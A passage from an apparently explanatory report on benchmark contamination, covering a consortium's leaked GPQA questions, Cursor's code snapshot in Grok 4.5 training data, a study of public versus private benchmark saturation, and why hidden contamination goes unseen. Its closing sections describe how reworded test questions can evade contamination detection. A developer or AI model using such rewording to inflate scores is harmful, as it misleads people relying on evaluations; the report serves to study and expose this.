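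But GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the margin of error on that lead is nearly 10 points. The odd result would have justified checking the training data, but not much more. Nobody has reported retraining the model without the leaked questions, so how much they raised the score is also unknown.

The consortium removed GPQA from its results, recalculated the averages for all the models it had compared, and published a corrected dataset. Its software now checks each benchmark against a list of approved training splits and searches the final data for word sequences shared with the benchmarks. The approved list is the more useful safeguard because the search would miss many paraphrases and translations.

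Nicolas Flores-Herr, a project participant, told The Decoder that the incident shows the value of openness, since outsiders could find the problem only because the data was public. That seems right, because perplexity-based tests on the finished model would probably have missed the reworded questions. Droste and colleagues note that most open model releases include only the weights. The consortium also says an evaluation on private questions confirmed the model's results, but that evaluation isn't independent because it came from Ellamind, a company that helped build the model.

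### Cursor's code in the training data of Grok 4.5

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI. Its documentation for the model appeared on 8 July 2026 (Tech Dev Notes, *Cursor Docs*, 2026). In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its code. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's coding benchmark.

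Cursor says the exact impact is unclear. It left CursorBench out of the announced results, removed the snapshot from the data for future models, and said it was working on a larger update to the benchmark.

The footnote doesn't explain how the snapshot helped. Epoch AI, a research group, describes CursorBench as a set of tasks from real sessions in Cursor's editor. If some of those sessions involved Cursor's own engineers, the snapshot might contain finished versions of the changes the tasks require. Or it might only have made the model familiar with the code.

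Removing the snapshot may not remove the whole advantage. Grok 4.5's training data also included trillions of tokens recording how developers and agents work in Cursor, and the benchmark's tasks come from the same kind of activity. Even if none of those tasks appeared in the data, the model was trained on far more of this type of work than most of its competitors.

A chart caption on Cursor's product page, *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, lists CursorBench among the model's results without the warning. Cursor reports that the later Grok 4.7 scored 48.6% on CursorBench 4.1.

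Outsiders could hardly have discovered this leak, because neither the training data nor Cursor's code is public. They know about it only because the company chose to disclose it rather than conceal it. The case also shows that a benchmark's private material can leak into training when the company that owns the benchmark also trains models.

### Private benchmarks and saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. This appears to cast doubt on the most obvious defence against contamination, which is keeping test questions private.

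A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together that it can no longer tell them apart. Akhtar and colleagues measure this from the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of questions n:

E = √((s₁ · (1 − s₁) + s₅ · (1 − s₅)) / √n)

saturation = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / E)²)

E is an estimate of the random error in the difference between the two scores. The result is 1 when the scores are equal and approaches 0 as the difference grows. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 were at 0.7 or above, which counts as high.

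The usual formula for random error divides by the number of questions, n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86% on 400 questions, the saturation is 0.86, whereas the usual formula would give 0.05. When Akhtar and colleagues swapped one formula for the other, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order, but only 18% remained in the same one of their five saturation categories.

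The comparison of public and private benchmarks is also very weak, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. About 52% of all the benchmarks were below the threshold for high saturation, so if private benchmarks were no different from the rest, all four would be below it about 7% of the time. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, a simple count would therefore not have been enough to show that privacy helps.

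Saturation does not measure contamination. Scores on a private benchmark will converge if the best models all become good at the task, even if none has trained on any of the benchmark's questions. Contamination can also reduce saturation. If one developer trains on a public benchmark and its model pulls ahead, the gap between first and fifth place grows.

The study offers some support for the view that secrecy alone won't keep a benchmark useful for comparing the best models, but it gives no reason to think that developers can train on private questions as easily as on public ones. A benchmark's age and number of questions predicted saturation more consistently than whether it was private. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that repeated optimisation for a fixed format pushes scores together over time, though they acknowledge that their analysis can't identify the cause.

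### Why known cases can't show how common evasion is

Contamination that a developer successfully hides does not become a public case. The known cases are therefore a biased sample, consisting mostly of contamination nobody tried to hide, and can't be used to estimate how many developers have hidden it successfully.

If outsiders discover half of all unhidden contamination and none of the hidden kind, and they know of 20 contaminated models, there are probably about 40 with unhidden contamination. They would know of the same 20 whether the number of models with hidden contamination was zero or 400. A longer list of known cases would improve only the estimate of unhidden contamination.

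The way these cases came to light makes the bias worse. Outsiders can see a model recite a bug fix because its developer didn't block such output, and they can find reworded questions in a dataset only if the developer publishes it. An open developer may therefore have more known incidents than a secretive one with worse data, so counting incidents is a poor way to judge which developers are careful.

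The controlled experiments show that some kinds of hidden contamination are possible, and developers have a motive, but this doesn't make it likely or show that anyone has done it. Godey and colleagues deliberately contaminated the Garlic versions of Gaperon, but they announced it as part of their research.

Finding reworded test questions in a training set wouldn't show that the developer meant to game contamination detection, because the questions can get there by accident, as they apparently did with Soofi S. To show intent, investigators would need evidence about the developer's decisions, such as records of staff running a contamination test, rewording the data because the model had failed, and then running the test again.
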